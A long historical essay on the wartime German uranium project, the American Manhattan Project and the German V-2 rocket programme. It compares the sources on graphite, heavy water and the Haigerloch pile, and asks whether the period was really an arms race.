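# Germany, the United States and the race for the atomic bomb, 1939–1945, with the German rocket programme

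## The physics of the bomb and the three wartime programmes

During the Second World War, Germany and the United States both ran secret programmes to exploit nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which two chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938. The German effort stayed small and produced neither a bomb nor a working reactor. The United States, with British help, spent nearly two billion dollars and dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most of the scientists who first pressed for the American bomb did so because they feared a German one. Over the same years, the German Army spent heavily on the V-2 ballistic missile, which the engineer Wernher von Braun and his team developed.

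Historians still disagree about why Germany built no bomb and whether "race" is the right word. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the case because they face a similar question about countries that hurry for fear of each other. All of these arguments depend on a little physics, above all on which steps towards a bomb were easy and which were hard.

### Fission and the chain reaction

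Every uranium atom has 92 protons in its nucleus, but the number of neutrons varies, so uranium has several isotopes of different weights. The two that matter are uranium-238, which makes up about 99.3% of natural uranium, and uranium-235, which makes up 0.7%.

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a far lighter element, among the products. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the nucleus had broken in two, as Gosling recounts in *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. The products weighed slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass had become energy. Frisch named the process fission. A single fission releases millions of times more energy than any chemical reaction, so the discovery interested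 armies at once.

Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If, on average, exactly one neutron from each fission causes another, the reaction runs steadily; with fewer it dies away, and with more it grows. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between one splitting atom and a useful quantity at more than twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of over a hundred billion billion. Growth on that scale takes about seventy doublings.

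A chain reaction in natural uranium breaks down because neutrons leave a fission at around 20 million metres a second, and at such speeds the plentiful uranium-238 tends to slow them and then absorb them without splitting. Slow neutrons travel at a couple of thousand metres a second. According to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of the early reactor experiments, a slow neutron is over 200 times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus that it meets than to be lost in a uranium-238 nucleus. This advantage is just large enough to make up for the scarcity of uranium-235, which uranium-238 outnumbers by about 140 to one.

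Physicists therefore slow the neutrons before the uranium-238 can absorb them, by spreading lumps of uranium through a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Very pure graphite works, and so does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and makes up about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water. The assembly of uranium and moderator is a nuclear reactor. In the 1940s people called it a pile, because the early ones were heaps of uranium and moderator, and they used the same word for smaller test assemblies that could not sustain a reaction.

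A reactor cannot be turned into an atomic bomb, because a chain reaction in slow neutrons takes too long. The material heats up and melts or blows itself apart while almost all of the uranium is still unsplit. A bomb needs a material in which fast neutrons keep the chain reaction going without a moderator, such as nearly pure uranium-235.

The amount of uranium-235 a bomb needs depends on how many neutrons escape through its surface. A small lump loses a larger share of its neutrons because it has more surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount that keeps enough neutrons inside for the reaction to sustain itself. In 1939 nobody had a reliable figure for it. A critical mass of tonnes would have put a bomb out of reach, while one of kilograms would have made it an industrial problem. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, another physicist from the German tradition, worked on the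 question in Birmingham in March 1940. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum was the first paper to show why a bomb of uranium-235 and fast neutrons was feasible. Its estimate of the critical mass was much too low, but the physics was sound.

### Two routes to a bomb

The first route is to extract the uranium-235. Raising its share, which is called enrichment, is hard because the two isotopes are chemically identical and no chemical process can separate them. A plant has to use their difference in weight, which is little more than 1%. Each pass through a separating machine therefore gains very little, and the plant has to repeat the operation many times.

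The American plants for enriching uranium, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion. By the end of the war they were using close to 1% of the electricity generated in the United States, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which uses the American figures to assess what Germany could have managed. The bomb itself was comparatively easy to design once the enriched uranium existed.

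The second route uses a reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, an element with 94 protons that wartime papers called "element 94". When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it does not split but changes into plutonium over the following days. This absorption hinders a chain reaction in natural uranium, but it also produces material for a bomb. Plutonium splits much as uranium-235 does, and because it is a different element from uranium, the two can be separated chemically.

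Plutonium could be made without enrichment plants, but it posed other problems. Making it required a large working reactor, which needed tonnes of very pure uranium and moderator. The used fuel was so radioactive that the Americans had to process it by remote control behind thick concrete. Plutonium also turned out to be liable to go off too early, so the simple design planned for uranium would have failed, and the physicists had to invent a far more demanding one. Even so, the plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington State, cost only about a third as much as Oak Ridge.

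Ord distinguishes the "insight" in such a project from the "grind", meaning steady progress that money and ordinary labour can produce. Enrichment was mostly grind, on an unprecedented scale. The plutonium bomb required more insight, which few people in the world could supply. The Americans did not know which route would succeed, so they paid for both. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

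### The German uranium project

Germany organised its uranium research early. In April 1939 the Hamburg physical chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the War Office that nuclear physics might yield very powerful explosives, and a civilian group held a conference on uranium in Berlin the same month. When war broke out in September, the Army Ordnance Office (Heereswaffenamt), which developed the German Army's weapons, took over from the civilian group. It ran the uranium project until early 1942, then gave it back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body. The scientists who took part formed the Uranverein, or Uranium Club.

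Their most famous member was Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who worked out the theory of the reactor. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), ranks Heisenberg and Harteck among the project's most important scientists; Harteck oversaw the attempts at enrichment and the production of heavy water. Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, was the main administrator and led a reactor group that competed with Heisenberg's. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger theorist close to Heisenberg, saw in 1940 that a reactor might produce a new explosive. Albert Speer, the munitions minister, was the politician who mattered most. He heard Heisenberg's report in June 1942 and approved only modest support. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime budget.

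### The American project and its British beginnings

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Britain was fighting for survival and could not afford the factories needed to build one. It sent the committee's report to Washington, and British scientists later went there too.

American interest had begun with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist. He had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission, and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. In August 1939 he helped prepare the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium bombs. Little money followed for two years. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the government's wartime research and reported directly to Roosevelt, then took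 the case to the White House. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, chaired the scientific reviews on which Bush relied and took charge of the reactor work.

The US Army took over construction in 1942, and the programme became the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who also oversaw construction of the Pentagon that year, commanded it from September. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico that designed the bombs. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944.

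### The German Army's rocket programme

The third programme, in which von Braun built rockets, did not involve fission. He had no part in directing nuclear research, including Heisenberg's work on reactors. The two men's projects competed for the same scarce resources but were not parts of one plan.

The German rocket and uranium programmes are easy to confuse because both came under Army Ordnance. Dornberger (1963), an Army officer and von Braun's military superior throughout the rocket programme, credited General Karl Becker of Army Ordnance with starting it. Becker set the first goals for military rockets in 1930, and in 1939, by then head of the Army Ordnance Office, he brought the Uranium Club under its control. Von Braun joined the rocket work in late 1932 as a student of twenty, when Army officers arranged for him to do a secret doctorate on liquid-fuel rockets. In the National WWII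 Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld describes how the programme grew with Hitler's rearmament, and how its leaders and Speer's ministry later chose to use concentration camp prisoners to build the missile.

The V-2, which its designers called the A-4, was not designed to carry an atomic bomb; missiles with nuclear warheads came only in the Cold War. Engineers ran wind-tunnel tests for its basic design in 1936 and 1937 (Spaceline, *History of Rocketry Chapter 4*), before anyone had discovered fission. The missile carried about a ton of ordinary high explosive and was so inaccurate that its crews could aim it only at a large urban area, as Neufeld (2020) explains in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*.

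Popp and colleagues put the cost of the V-2 at two billion marks, some 200 times their figure for the uranium project, and judge that it burdened the German economy about as much as the Manhattan Project's two billion dollars burdened the American one. They also date the V-2 programme from mid-1942 and say Speer started it after losing hope of an atomic bomb. That cannot be right for the programme as a whole, which was almost ten years old by then. It might describe the push towards mass production, though Neufeld places Hitler's approval of production after the first successful flight, in October 1942. Germany therefore did not choose the rocket over the bomb in June 1942.

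### The three programmes side by side

The dates below for the two nuclear programmes come mainly from Reed and Gosling. Those for the rocket come from Neufeld, with the events of 1943 from Popular Science's *Was The V-2 A Nazi Weapon?*

| Year | German uranium project | American project, with Britain | German Army rocket programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | December: Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin | | Already six years old |
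| 1939 | April: first uranium conference. September: the Army takes control | August: Einstein's letter. October: Roosevelt sets up a Uranium Committee | |
| 1940 | Summer: von Weizsäcker sees a route to a reactor-made explosive | March: Frisch–Peierls memorandum. June: Bush takes charge of defence research | The programme struggles for priority with Hitler |
| 1941 | December: the Army decides to cut its funding and give up control | July: MAUD report. October: Bush briefs Roosevelt | |
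| 1942 | June: Heisenberg reports to Speer, who approves modest support | June: Roosevelt approves pilot plants. September: Groves takes command. December: first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | October: first successful A-4 flight |
| 1943 | Summer: part of Heisenberg's institute leaves Berlin because of the bombing | Building starts at Oak Ridge and Hanford; Los Alamos opens | July: von Braun and Dornberger win Hitler over. August: British bombers raid the Peenemünde rocket centre |
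| 1944 | Reactor experiments continue on a small scale | September: first Hanford reactor starts | September: first V-2s fired at Paris and London |
| 1945 | April: American troops capture the last German pile | July: first test. August: Hiroshima and Nagasaki | March: V-2 attacks end |

### What makes a race

A race, strictly, is a contest in which each of two parties hurries in response to the other. In a one-sided race, only one party hurries, because it wrongly believes that the other is hurrying too. Two countries can also want the same weapon without racing for it, since each may have its own reasons and neither may know what the other is doing.

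The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) uses the term "mistaken sprint" for much the same thing. A sprint is a national crash programme that uses a large share of resources to get a technology early. The essay classes the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American output in 1944, as a mistaken sprint, along with the American rush for long-range missiles in the late 1950s. Experts then believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, but in 1961 American intelligence counted four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones.

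Whether the atomic case fits the definition depends on both what people believed and what they did, and each needs separate evidence. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project, which is evidence of American motives but does not show that anyone in Germany was hurrying. The answer may also change with the date. German and American reactor experiments were at a roughly similar stage until the middle of 1942, though they differed in scale, but a year later the Americans were far ahead. A mistaken belief can also be reasonable. Despite its warnings, the *Bulletin* essay holds that the American scientists were right to press for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany.

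## The German uranium project, 1939–1945

### From two letters to an Army project

In April 1939, two groups of German scientists independently wrote to the authorities about fission. At Göttingen, the physicist Georg Joos heard his colleague Wilhelm Hanle lecture on fission and told the education ministry about a possible new source of energy. In Hamburg, Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April, four months before the war, arguing that the first country to use nuclear explosives would have a great advantage over the others. Harteck later gave a more mundane motive for the letter, recalling that scientific research had no support in those days (quoted in Popp and de Klerk, 2023, *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*).

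Joos's letter reached Abraham Esau, who was responsible for physics at the Reich Research Council. Esau called a conference in Berlin (on 24 April according to Popp and de Klerk, 29 April according to Reed). The participants recommended securing all the uranium in Germany and banning its export. Separately, Erich Schumann, who headed the research department of the Army Ordnance Office, had his staff collect everything published on fission, and in June the office set up a nuclear physics section under Diebner. General Becker, the head of the office, had the power to settle the rivalry. Around the outbreak of war, the Army told Esau to stop, took his uranium oxide and drafted the Göttingen physicists into military service.

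Diebner then summoned leading nuclear physicists to Berlin on 16 September 1939 and held a second conference ten days later. Heisenberg was to work out the theory of chain reactions, and Harteck would continue working on isotope separation. Schumann wanted to centralise the work at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, refused to take German citizenship and left for the United States in January 1940, and Schumann gave the institute to Diebner. The staff thought Diebner a mediocre scientist and secured Heisenberg as an adviser. From then on, Diebner and Heisenberg led separate groups building piles. Becker killed himself in April 1940, after the high command blamed him for a shortage of ammunition. His successor, General Emil Leeb, took little interest in research.

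The project never became centralised. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people at 22 institutes in 12 cities, and nearly all of them already worked at those institutes. The institutes continued to pay their salaries, while the Army paid for materials and equipment. The total for the whole war was about 10 million marks, or some four million dollars at the 1940 exchange rate. The Leipzig group that ran Heisenberg's pile experiments consisted of the physicist Robert Döpel, his wife Klara, who was a lawyer, and one technician. Project members sent their results to the Army, which stamped most of them secret and decided which other groups could read them. The Army did not always protect its own project. In 1941 it called up ten of the Berlin institute's younger staff as soldiers.

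### Heisenberg's theory and the choice of moderator

Heisenberg delivered the theory in two parts, in December 1939 and February 1940. He wrote that enriching the uranium was the surest way to build a reactor, and that greater enrichment would allow a smaller reactor. Enrichment was also, he wrote, the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than existing ones. For a reactor that used natural uranium, he named heavy water and very pure carbon as possible moderators.

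Heisenberg expected a running reactor to stabilise itself at about 800°C, because uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter. Nobody in the project corrected this mistake. The neutrons slow down mostly in the moderator, outside the uranium, so the effect is far too weak to rely on, yet none of the German piles had control rods.

The choice between heavy water and carbon depended on how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Physicists express the chance of absorption as a cross section, the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns. Heisenberg's figure for carbon, 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), was an estimate, not a measurement. In April 1940 his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon pile would multiply neutrons about a tenth as much as a heavy-water pile, and would not multiply them at all if carbon's cross section exceeded 7.8 millibarns.

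As a short cut, Harteck borrowed 15 tons of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) from the chemical industry to use as a moderator, and asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they could lend him. They sent 185 kilograms. Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tons of uranium oxide would have been enough for a self-sustaining reaction. With so little uranium, Harteck could measure how neutrons spread through the ice but could not start a chain reaction.

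Carbon also had to be almost free of boron, which absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as strongly as carbon does. Joos and Hanle reported in March 1940 that a reactor could tolerate at most about one boron atom per million. They tested charcoal, graphite and medicinal carbon, and found that only carbon made from sugar or starch was pure enough. Heating graphite with a powerful electric current did not remove the boron. But a spectroscopist in Berlin had found no boron in a sample of electrographite, the high-grade graphite used for industrial electrodes. The experimental physicist Walther Bothe of Heidelberg thought electrographite worth testing.

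### The graphite measurement

In January 1941 Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen built a sphere 110 centimetres across from blocks of Siemens electrographite, placed a neutron source at the centre and lowered the sphere into water. They wanted to find the diffusion length, a measure of how far slow neutrons travel through a material before it absorbs them. Some of the neutrons slowed down in the water and drifted back into the graphite. To isolate these, Bothe and Jensen took readings with and without a jacket of cadmium, a metal that blocks slow neutrons. They then compared the difference between the two readings near the centre with the difference near the edge. The more neutrons the graphite absorbed, the more sharply the difference would fall towards the centre.

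They found a diffusion length of 36 centimetres, where Heisenberg's assumptions implied 61. The absorption cross section follows from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

in which N is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume, σₛ the cross section for scattering (deflecting a neutron without absorbing it) and L the diffusion length. Because L is squared, the shortfall meant that the graphite absorbed nearly three times as much as Heisenberg had assumed, or about 9 millibarns.

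Impurities might have explained this, so Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the 3.3 grams of ash that remained. If impurities had caused all the extra absorption, the ash should have stopped about 25% of the neutrons, but it stopped 7%. They attributed the remaining absorption to the carbon itself, put pure carbon's absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, and concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator except with enriched uranium.

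For decades most writers treated this as a blunder that deprived Germany of the easier moderator. Heisenberg encouraged that view, saying in a 1967 interview that nitrogen in air trapped between the blocks had absorbed the neutrons. Reed (2020) also calls the result an experimental error and reports the suggestion that the graphite contained boron and cadmium.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reach a different verdict after simulating the experiment with modern data. Bothe and Jensen used a scattering cross section of 4 barns from the pre-war literature, when the correct value was 4.93. This made their absorption figure for the graphite about 20% too high, when it should have been 7.7 millibarns. Air gaps cannot have mattered much, since even 1% of air would have raised the figure to 17.7 millibarns. Hanle, however,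 examined the same Siemens graphite a few months later and eventually found about seven boron atoms per million, and simulating the graphite with that amount of boron also gave 7.7 millibarns. Much of the boron had escaped as vapour when Bothe burned the graphite, by a process that chemists did not understand until the 1950s.

Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon but right that the best German graphite was unsuitable. Pure carbon has an absorption cross-section of about 3.15 millibarns, very near Heisenberg's guess. Popp and colleagues, who cite this work in 2026, go too far when they call the measurement absolutely correct.

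Popp and de Klerk had themselves taken the opposite view in 2023, when they called the rejection of carbon scientifically unconvincing and blamed it for a two-year delay. They cited a 1947 letter to Heisenberg in which a former Siemens manager said that the firm could have supplied purer graphite if anyone had asked. They also cited a 1980 calculation by the reactor physicist Lothar Koester, who found that a larger graphite pile would have worked even with Bothe's figure. Park and colleagues reply that the manager was probably thinking of purification in a hotter furnace, which removes metals but not boron, and that Koester's pile would have been impractically large. Nobody can know what the manager meant, but the chlorine treatment that does remove boron dates from 1947, which counts against his claim.

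The American experience also makes the charge of blunder look unfair. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the American pile experiments, burned graphite in New York in the same month as Bothe and found that the ash showed less than half the boron absorption he expected. Szilard suspected that boron had evaporated, as Hanle soon would in Germany. A physicist at the American manufacturer thought this unlikely, as Bothe did. An unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which physicists found in the winter of 1941–42, saved the American graphite pile. German manufacturers had used imported American petroleum coke until January 1940 and then had to turn increasingly to coke from coal.

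Nobody has found a document that records the decision to use heavy water. Popp and colleagues date it to May 1940 but also say it rested on Bothe and Jensen's measurement, which came eight months later. The Army did give its reasons in a report of February 1942. Its officials knew by then that boron had affected the measurement and that carbon itself probably absorbed fewer neutrons than Bothe thought. They still rejected carbon because they considered it practically impossible to produce in a purer form.

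Heavy water was the alternative. When the war began, only the Norsk Hydro works near Rjukan in Norway produced it on any scale. Germany occupied Norway in April 1940. The plant passed electricity through water to make hydrogen for fertiliser, and at first produced only about 10 kilograms of heavy water a month as a by-product. Harteck developed a better process that eventually raised this to 180 kilograms. Germany had too little cheap electricity to copy the Norwegian method. The Army's report described other processes that could run alongside German power stations and chemical works, but the project never had a full-scale plant of its own.

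### The attempts at enrichment

Harteck and Groth began with the separation tube, a tall tube with one hot and one cold wall, which two German chemists had invented in 1938. In a gas containing two isotopes, the lighter molecules tend to gather at the hot wall and rise, while the heavier ones sink along the cold wall. This method, called thermal diffusion, worked well for light elements. But the only practical gas containing uranium is uranium hexafluoride, whose large, soft molecules separated far less than Harteck and Groth had expected. They gave up the method in the autumn of 1941.

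Harteck and Groth turned to centrifuges, which spin the gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate towards the outer wall. Centrifuges suit heavy elements because the separation depends on the difference between the two isotopes' masses, which is three units for uranium, rather than on their ratio. They adopted an American design by Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia and had the Anschütz company build it, but shortages and air raids delayed the work. After the war Beams examined their work and judged that in 1945 they were still far behind where his group had been at the end of 1943, when the Americans stopped funding centrifuges. Decades of work on materials have since made centrifuges the most economical way to enrich uranium.

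Germany made even less headway with element 94. Without a working reactor, the only practical way to make samples was with a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral. Bothe was building one in Heidelberg, but it did not run until 1944. German chemists detected element 93, which decays into element 94, but they never isolated element 94.

### The decisions of 1942

By the end of 1941 the German advance had stalled outside Moscow, and the Army had to concentrate on weapons it could soon use. On 5 December Schumann told the directors of the uranium institutes that the work was justified only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future, which Popp and de Klerk take to mean about nine months. After a meeting on 16 December the Army decided to cut its funding sharply and hand the project back to the Reich Research Council.

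*Energy Production from Uranium* summed up what the project had achieved. The Army's staff prepared the report, which ran to more than 130 pages and drew on about 140 secret papers, for a conference in late February 1942. They recommended building a self-sustaining pile as soon as there was enough uranium and heavy water. The next tasks would be to develop the pile into a usable machine, to adapt it for military purposes such as driving ships, and to produce an explosive from uranium-235 or element 94. The staff did not think the prospects for an explosive could yet be judged reliably.

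Historians have drawn opposite conclusions from this document because it is inconsistent. The introduction and closing remarks, which Diebner probably wrote, hold out the prospect of an explosive made from element 94. As Popp and colleagues point out, the technical chapters contain no work on it. Only an appendix mentions von Weizsäcker's idea. An officer who read only the introduction would have thought the project was much closer to a weapon than the experiments justified. The technical chapters are the better guide to the state of the work in early 1942.

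That spring, Heisenberg and Döpel's fourth pile at Leipzig, L-IV, gave the project its best experimental result. It consisted of layers of uranium powder and heavy water inside an aluminium sphere about 80 centimetres across. It held 140 kilograms of heavy water and between 570 and 750 kilograms of uranium, depending on the account. The physicists sank it in a tank of water and placed a neutron source at the centre. About 1% more neutrons reached the surface than the source emitted, which meant that fission was producing more neutrons than the uranium and heavy water absorbed. This was the first such result in Germany. Heisenberg and Döpel concluded that simply enlarging the pile would give a working reactor, and estimated that they would need about five tons of heavy water and ten tons of solid uranium metal.

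Heisenberg reported to Speer in early June 1942 (on the 6th according to Reed, on the 4th in many other accounts). Harteck, Hahn and Diebner attended, as did General Leeb and Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who was in charge of aircraft production. Heisenberg discussed the military uses of fission but advised that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker in Berlin for a large pile.

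Much of the familiar detail about this meeting comes from Speer's memoirs, published in 1969. Popp and de Klerk cite only the memoirs for Speer's private conclusion that no bomb would be ready during the war. They also cite only the memoirs for the story that Speer offered to build cyclotrons at least as large as the American ones, and that Heisenberg declined because Germany lacked the experience. Milch's recollection that the scientists were unconvincing also dates from after the war. Speer's approval of a larger reactor experiment, rather than a weapons programme, is better evidence than these later recollections.

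A little over two weeks later, on 23 June, L-IV blew up. Water had reacted with the uranium powder and released hydrogen, which exploded. Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped injury, but the uranium and heavy water were lost, and the Leipzig group built no more piles.

The change of management did little to unify the project. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, became president of the Reich Research Council, and Esau returned as its plenipotentiary for nuclear physics, with little real power. Heisenberg took over the Berlin institute, and Diebner moved to the Army's testing ground at Gottow, south of the city, where his group continued its work. In 1943 the Army stopped funding that group too, and the council took over the funding. The physicist Walther Gerlach, who had demanded full authority over the money, replaced Esau at the start of 1944, but he still let the two groups work separately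 until almost the end of the war.

### Diebner's cubes and the loss of the Norwegian supply

The two groups disagreed about the shape of the uranium. Heisenberg arranged it in plates because, according to Popp and de Klerk, they made the calculations easier. Diebner preferred separate lumps surrounded by moderator. Neutrons escape sooner from a lump than from a wide plate.

Diebner's first pile, built in the summer of 1942, was a honeycomb of paraffin wax with 25 tons of uranium oxide powder in 6,802 cells. The paraffin was a poor moderator, and the pile produced no increase in neutrons. His second pile, with 108 cubes of uranium metal in frozen heavy water, did better than any earlier German pile. In late 1943 he hung 240 cubes on thin wires in about 590 kilograms of liquid heavy water, and 6% more neutrons left the pile than the source supplied. Heisenberg's group nevertheless used uranium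 plates for its next two large piles in Berlin, in 1944.

Both groups got their heavy water from the same plant at Rjukan, in Norway, and the Allies were trying to cut off the supply. After a British glider raid failed disastrously in November 1942, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the plant's heavy-water cells in February 1943. The plant was producing again within months, so American bombers attacked it that November. The Germans then decided to move the remaining stock to Germany, and in February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake. The bombing and the sinking both killed Norwegian civilians.

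These attacks may well have prevented a German reactor, though not a bomb, since nobody in Germany was building one. In early 1942 the Army was preparing to expand the Norwegian works to four or five tons a year. Even at 180 kilograms a month, the plant would have needed only about two years and four months to produce the five tons that Heisenberg and Döpel wanted. If it had started after the Leipzig result, it would have finished by late 1944. The last German pile had only a ton and a half of heavy water. The attacks were not the only cause, since Germany had also failed to build plants of its own, and the two groups divided what heavy water there was.

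### The last pile at Haigerloch

Bombing drove most of the project out of Berlin. In January 1945 Gerlach ordered Heisenberg's group to evacuate as it was preparing its largest pile, B-VIII, and the physicists rebuilt it in a rock-cut cellar at Haigerloch, a village in south-western Germany. They had finally adopted Diebner's uranium cubes, and hung 664 of them, each five centimetres across, on 78 wires in a cylinder of heavy water surrounded by graphite to reflect escaping neutrons. Heisenberg knew that cubes of six or seven centimetres would have worked better, but his group used those left over from Gottow and made more to match. The only safety device was a block of cadmium to throw into the pile. As the physicists pumped in the heavy water, the neutron count rose, but the tank filled before the reaction could sustain itself.

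The multiplication factor, k, measures how close the Germans came to a self-sustaining reaction. It is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, and the reaction sustains itself when k reaches 1. Grasso, Oppici and colleagues (2009) simulated the pile, and their results agreed with the "multiplication" of 6.7 that the Germans had measured. The researchers took this to mean a k of about 0.85, and Reed and others repeated that figure.

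That value of k is almost certainly too low. Park, Zhao and colleagues, in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, trace the error to a misreading of the figure 6.7, which was a ratio between neutron counts at two places in the apparatus and cannot be converted into k by the formula that Grasso and colleagues used. The earlier simulation had also treated each chain of cubes as a uniform cylinder of mixed materials, which lowers the result. Park and colleagues modelled the cubes individually and obtained 0.938. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025) used different software and obtained 0.952 in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*. The two results agree well, given how incomplete the records of the pile are.

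Each generation of neutrons was thus about 5 or 6% smaller than the last. The simulations show that the pile was much further from sustaining a chain reaction than this figure suggests, or than Heisenberg later claimed. In 1947 he wrote that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough, and the next year that the pile's volume needed to increase by not quite half. Park and colleagues calculate a minimum of 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres of heavy water, against the 664 cubes and 1,400 litres at Haigerloch. Wiesenmüller and colleagues think the available uranium could have been enough in a wider vessel, but they too find that the pile needed almost two and a half times as much heavy water.

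This also casts doubt on a claim by Karl Wirtz, who helped to design B-VIII, that the project could have built a self-sustaining pile if it had pooled its materials. According to Park and colleagues, the Haigerloch group had most of the project's uranium but only about half of its heavy water. Pooling would therefore have raised the heavy water from 1,400 litres to about 2,800, which was still too little for a self-sustaining pile.

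French troops reached Haigerloch on 22 April 1945 and paid no attention to the cellar. The Alsos mission, the American unit sent to find out what German nuclear scientists had done, arrived the next day and soon took the pile apart. The Germans had buried the cubes in a field and hidden the heavy water in petrol cans in a mill, and the mission recovered both. Reed writes that the Allied officers then blew up the cave, but the title of Thorwart and Fechter (2001), *Haigerloch Cave Survived the War*, indicates that the cave is still there, so they can only have destroyed the equipment.

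### Claims of a German nuclear test

A few writers hold that Germany got much further than this. The historian Rainer Karlsch argued in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005) that Diebner's group had tested small nuclear devices, one of them in Thuringia in March 1945, and the American scientist Todd Rider has since made a similar case for a larger secret programme. Karlsch drew on documents from Moscow and on witnesses who recalled a great flash and many dead. Most historians reject the claim, mainly because Germany lacked the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a fission bomb. Popp and colleagues describe Karlsch's bombs as attempts to set off nuclear fusion by compressing material with ordinary explosives, and consider them physically impossible. The Alsos mission searched laboratories, questioned the scientists and collected some 400 secret reports without finding even a preliminary stage of bomb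 development. Reed also reports a 2015 forensic study of a surviving cube and plate from the project. The uranium had never been enriched and contained no more plutonium than occurs in nature. Two samples cannot rule out a secret stock elsewhere, but neither Karlsch nor Rider has produced any material from one.

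## The American project and the fear of a German lead, 1939–1943

The people who pressed for an American bomb before 1943 did not know how small the German project was. They knew that Berlin chemists had discovered fission, that able physicists had stayed in Germany and, from 1940, that a large institute in Berlin was working on uranium. They inferred the rest from their own progress, assuming that the Germans had learned as much as they had. They feared a German bomb from the start, but for more than two years this fear led to very little spending. Spending rose steeply only after British physicists had shown that a bomb was practicable.

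### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard had kept the idea of a chain reaction secret since 1933, and had given his patent on it to the British Navy to keep it from being published. When news of fission reached the United States in January 1939, he guessed that Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris would soon have the same idea. He planned to ask them to keep it secret, but then caught a bad cold. According to Ord, by the time he recovered, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction independently.

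Joliot-Curie's group refused to withhold its results. It published two papers in *Nature*, on 18 March and 22 April 1939, and the second showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Two days later, Harteck and Groth wrote to the German War Office. Szilard had more success in the United States, where he persuaded Fermi to withhold his results on graphite and the physicist Louis Turner to withhold a paper on the idea of a plutonium bomb. Fermi had wanted to publish, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected to secrecy on principle. Szilard probably would not have persuaded anyone without the fear of Germany.

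It is unclear whether the silence held the Germans back. In 1941 Bothe could have checked his graphite measurement against an American figure if one had been published. But Soviet physicists published work on graphite and heavy water as moderators in an American journal in 1940, and according to Ord the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Von Weizsäcker thought of element 94 that summer independently of Turner. Secrecy also led Soviet physicists to infer that there was an American bomb project, because well-known names had vanished from the journals.

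### The Einstein letter

By the summer of 1939 Szilard wanted money and uranium as well as secrecy. The US Navy had responded to an earlier approach only by asking to be kept informed, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945. In July, Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee, went to see Einstein, and their talks led to a letter to Roosevelt dated 2 August.

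Einstein told the president that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium could probably be achieved soon, and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, though much less certain. As evidence of German interest, he wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. This evidence was thin, but Germany was indeed interested in uranium, and the Berlin conference in April had recommended a ban on exports. Einstein asked only for a go-between for the physicists and the government, help with supplies of ore, and faster research, which private donors might pay for.

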